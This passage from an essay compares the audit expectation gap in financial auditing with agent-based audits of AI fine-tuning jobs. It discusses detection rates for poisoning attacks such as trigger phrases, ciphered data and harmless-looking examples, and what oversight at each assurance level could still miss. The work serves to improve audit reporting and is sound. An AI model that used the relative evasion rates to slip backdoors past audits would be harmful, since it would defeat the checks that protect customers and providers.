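Porter's breakdown of the gap supports the critics. If it is right, even perfect education would close only about a third of the gap, and closing the rest would take better standards and better work by auditors. ACCA, which represents accountants, also says that public ignorance does not excuse auditors from doing more. But higher standards cost money, and the people who want them may not want to pay. In ACCA's survey, 34% of respondents would accept a small increase in fees for the changes they recommended. In four of the 11 countries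 surveyed, people favoured audits that took less time.

### Responsibility for detecting fraud

Some auditors have also been unsure whether their job includes detecting fraud. Pierce and Kilcommins cite a 1991 study in which almost half of the auditors considered it one of their duties, and treat that belief as a misunderstanding. When the IAASB revised ISA 240, the international fraud standard, it largely agreed with those auditors.

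In its draft, the board moved the description of the auditor's duty ahead of management's. It also separated the duty from the passage on the limits of an audit, so that the limits would not seem to weaken it. Some respondents objected that the new order might suggest that auditors, not managers, had the main responsibility for fraud. A smaller number wanted the standard to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud at all. They pointed out that the draft never explicitly gave auditors that responsibility, and that auditors don't decide whether fraud has legally occurred.

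The IAASB refused. It reasoned that auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement, including misstatement from fraud, so detecting such misstatements is part of their job. Whether the conduct legally amounts to fraud is a separate question. The board also declined to list more limitations in the standard, such as auditors' inability to search for and seize documents, because a longer list could make the duty less clear.

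The final standard still doesn't state the duty that plainly. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires auditors to plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance. The next paragraph gives "primary responsibility for the prevention and detection of fraud" to management and those charged with governance, usually the board of directors. A later paragraph describes an "unavoidable risk" that even a properly performed audit will miss some material misstatements, but doesn't accept this as a reason to settle for less than persuasive evidence. The clearest statement that detection is part of the auditor's job is in the IAASB's explanation of its decisions, which is not part of the standard.

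Each of these provisions is reasonable, but after an auditor misses a fraud, investors can cite the duty to obtain reasonable assurance, and the auditor can cite the unavoidable risk. Because nobody has put a number on reasonable assurance, the miss doesn't show who is right.

### What auditors tell readers

Auditors do disclose these limits. ISA 700, the international standard on audit reports, requires them to explain that reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that an audit will detect every material misstatement. In reports on listed companies, they also describe key audit matters, the most significant issues in that year's audit.

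There is little evidence that longer reports change what people believe. Innes, Brown and Hatherly concluded in 1991 that an expanded report could reduce the gap by informing readers about what auditors do. But all five groups of Irish students understood audit reports better than any other topic, both before and after the year's teaching, so people can understand the report fairly well and still misunderstand the work behind it. Most people don't understand even the report that well. When ACCA asked what an audit report contains, no more than half of the respondents chose any single item on the list. ACCA also quotes Britain's competition authority as saying that most people will never read an auditor's opinion.

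Even a careful reader can't learn from a clean report how much the audit has reduced the chance of fraud. Suppose that ten of 100 companies have committed a material fraud, and that their auditors detect two of the ten and raise no false alarms. The auditors issue 98 clean reports, and 90 of them (92%) are right, but 90% of the companies had committed no material fraud to begin with. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of fraud only from 10% to about 8%.

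### What "passed" would mean

The contrast is sharper for fine-tuning audits if harmful jobs are rarer than corporate frauds. If a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, an agent that performs like Egler and colleagues' agent at a threshold of 9 will pass about 9,894, including four or five of the harmful ones. The provider could truthfully advertise that 99.96% of the models it passes are harmless, although 99.9% were harmless before the audit.

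The word "passed" also doesn't show the score. With a threshold of 9, a provider would pass a model that behaved properly in every test and scored 1, but also one that scored 8, as the insecure-software model did in one published audit. Even a score of 1 covers only the tests the agent thought to run. At that threshold, "passed" means that the agent, with its tools and budget, found nothing it considered bad enough for a 9.

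Customers could easily read too much into a clean report, and Porter's three parts help show who should change what. A customer who believes that a passed model can never give a harmful answer has an unreasonable expectation, because no auditor can try every prompt. Having a cheap model read the whole dataset, or combining several audits, seems worth the cost, but no standard for fine-tuning audits appears to require either, so omitting them falls under deficient standards. Performance is deficient when an agent has the right tool and doesn't use it, as often happened in *AuditBench*.

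A provider can measure deficient performance better than Porter could, because it can compare the agent's transcripts with the agent's instructions. Porter had to ask people how well they thought auditors did their job. To measure the other two parts, the provider would have to ask customers what they think "passed" means and compare their answers with what the agent does.

### When the responsible party may be the adversary

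If a provider copied the fraud standard and gave developers the primary responsibility for preventing harm, that would not stop a malicious developer who works alone. The arrangement makes some sense in a company, where directors, internal auditors and other managers may be honest even if the finance director isn't. A developer working alone has no such colleagues, so assigning responsibility only settles who is to blame afterwards.

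Honest developers can reasonably share responsibility for checking a fine-tuned model. A hospital, for example, knows its patients better than the provider does and should test how its model answers them. But the provider can't reliably tell honest developers from malicious ones in advance, so it has to plan each audit as if nobody else will check the model. The provider also trains the model and decides whether to release it, so it has some of the responsibilities that the fraud standard assigns to management. For a submitted model, those responsibilities fall on whoever decides to host or buy it.

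### An example of an accurate report

A more accurate report on a hosted job might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Model | A customer-service model that the provider trained on 8,000 examples. |
| Work done | A small model read all 8,000 examples. The agent read 40 of them and sent 150 prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It also ran 330 harmful requests, with and without two phrases that recur in the data. |
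| Result | Risk score of 2 out of 10. The provider blocks models that score 6 or more. |
| False positives | In trials, the agent wrongly flagged 12 of 2,000 different harmless jobs (0.6%). |
| Not tested | Other trigger phrases, languages other than English, conversations of more than ten turns, and use with outside software. |
| Validity | The report lapses if anyone changes the weights, the model's standing instructions or the software it can use. |

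The report would also give the agent's detection rate for each type of attack, measured on harmful jobs that the provider had planted:

| Type of attack | Planted jobs flagged | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful examples | 49 of 50 | 98% |
| Harmful examples in a cipher | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| Trigger phrase | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Examples that all look harmless | 10 of 50 | 20% |

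The average detection rate is 62%, but the rate varies widely by type of attack. A pass cuts the odds that a job contains openly harmful examples to about a fiftieth of what they were, but it cuts the odds of an attack made of harmless-looking examples by only about a fifth. Each type was also tested with only fifty planted jobs, so the true detection rate for the harmless-looking attacks, measured at 20%, could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

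A malicious developer could use the second table to choose an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, suggests that auditors handle sensitive findings by publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A provider could likewise publish the average of 62% and the lowest rate of 20% without naming the attack that produced the lowest rate. Customers need the lowest rate because attackers choose their own method.

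The line on validity follows another recommendation in the proposal, that findings should state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a model can become much easier to misuse when it is given access to a new tool, even if its weights stay the same.

### Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of an AI company:

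| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model and the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence, including samples of logs, and interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training |
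| 3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware and logs, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year.

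This scheme gives readers more information about an audit's limits than a clean audit opinion does. It states that audits at the two lower levels may catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception, and it lists what each level could miss. But it gives no detection rates, so "high assurance" is about as vague as "reasonable assurance". The proposal could also create an expectation gap among people who read only its summary, which states that auditors at the highest level can rule out materially significant deception. The detailed description states that new evasion techniques could still succeed.

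Fine-tuning audits don't fit neatly into any level. If the auditor can only query a submitted model, the audit resembles level 1, which also relies on the developer's word. If the auditor also obtains the weights and verifies the training, it has some of the evidence required for level 3. In a hosted job, the provider has that evidence from the start, but its agent may spend only a few minutes on the job.

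The provider can be almost certain which data produced the model and still know little about how the model will respond to a prompt the agent didn't try. A single confidence level would hide that difference, so the provider should report one for the data and another for the model's behavior.
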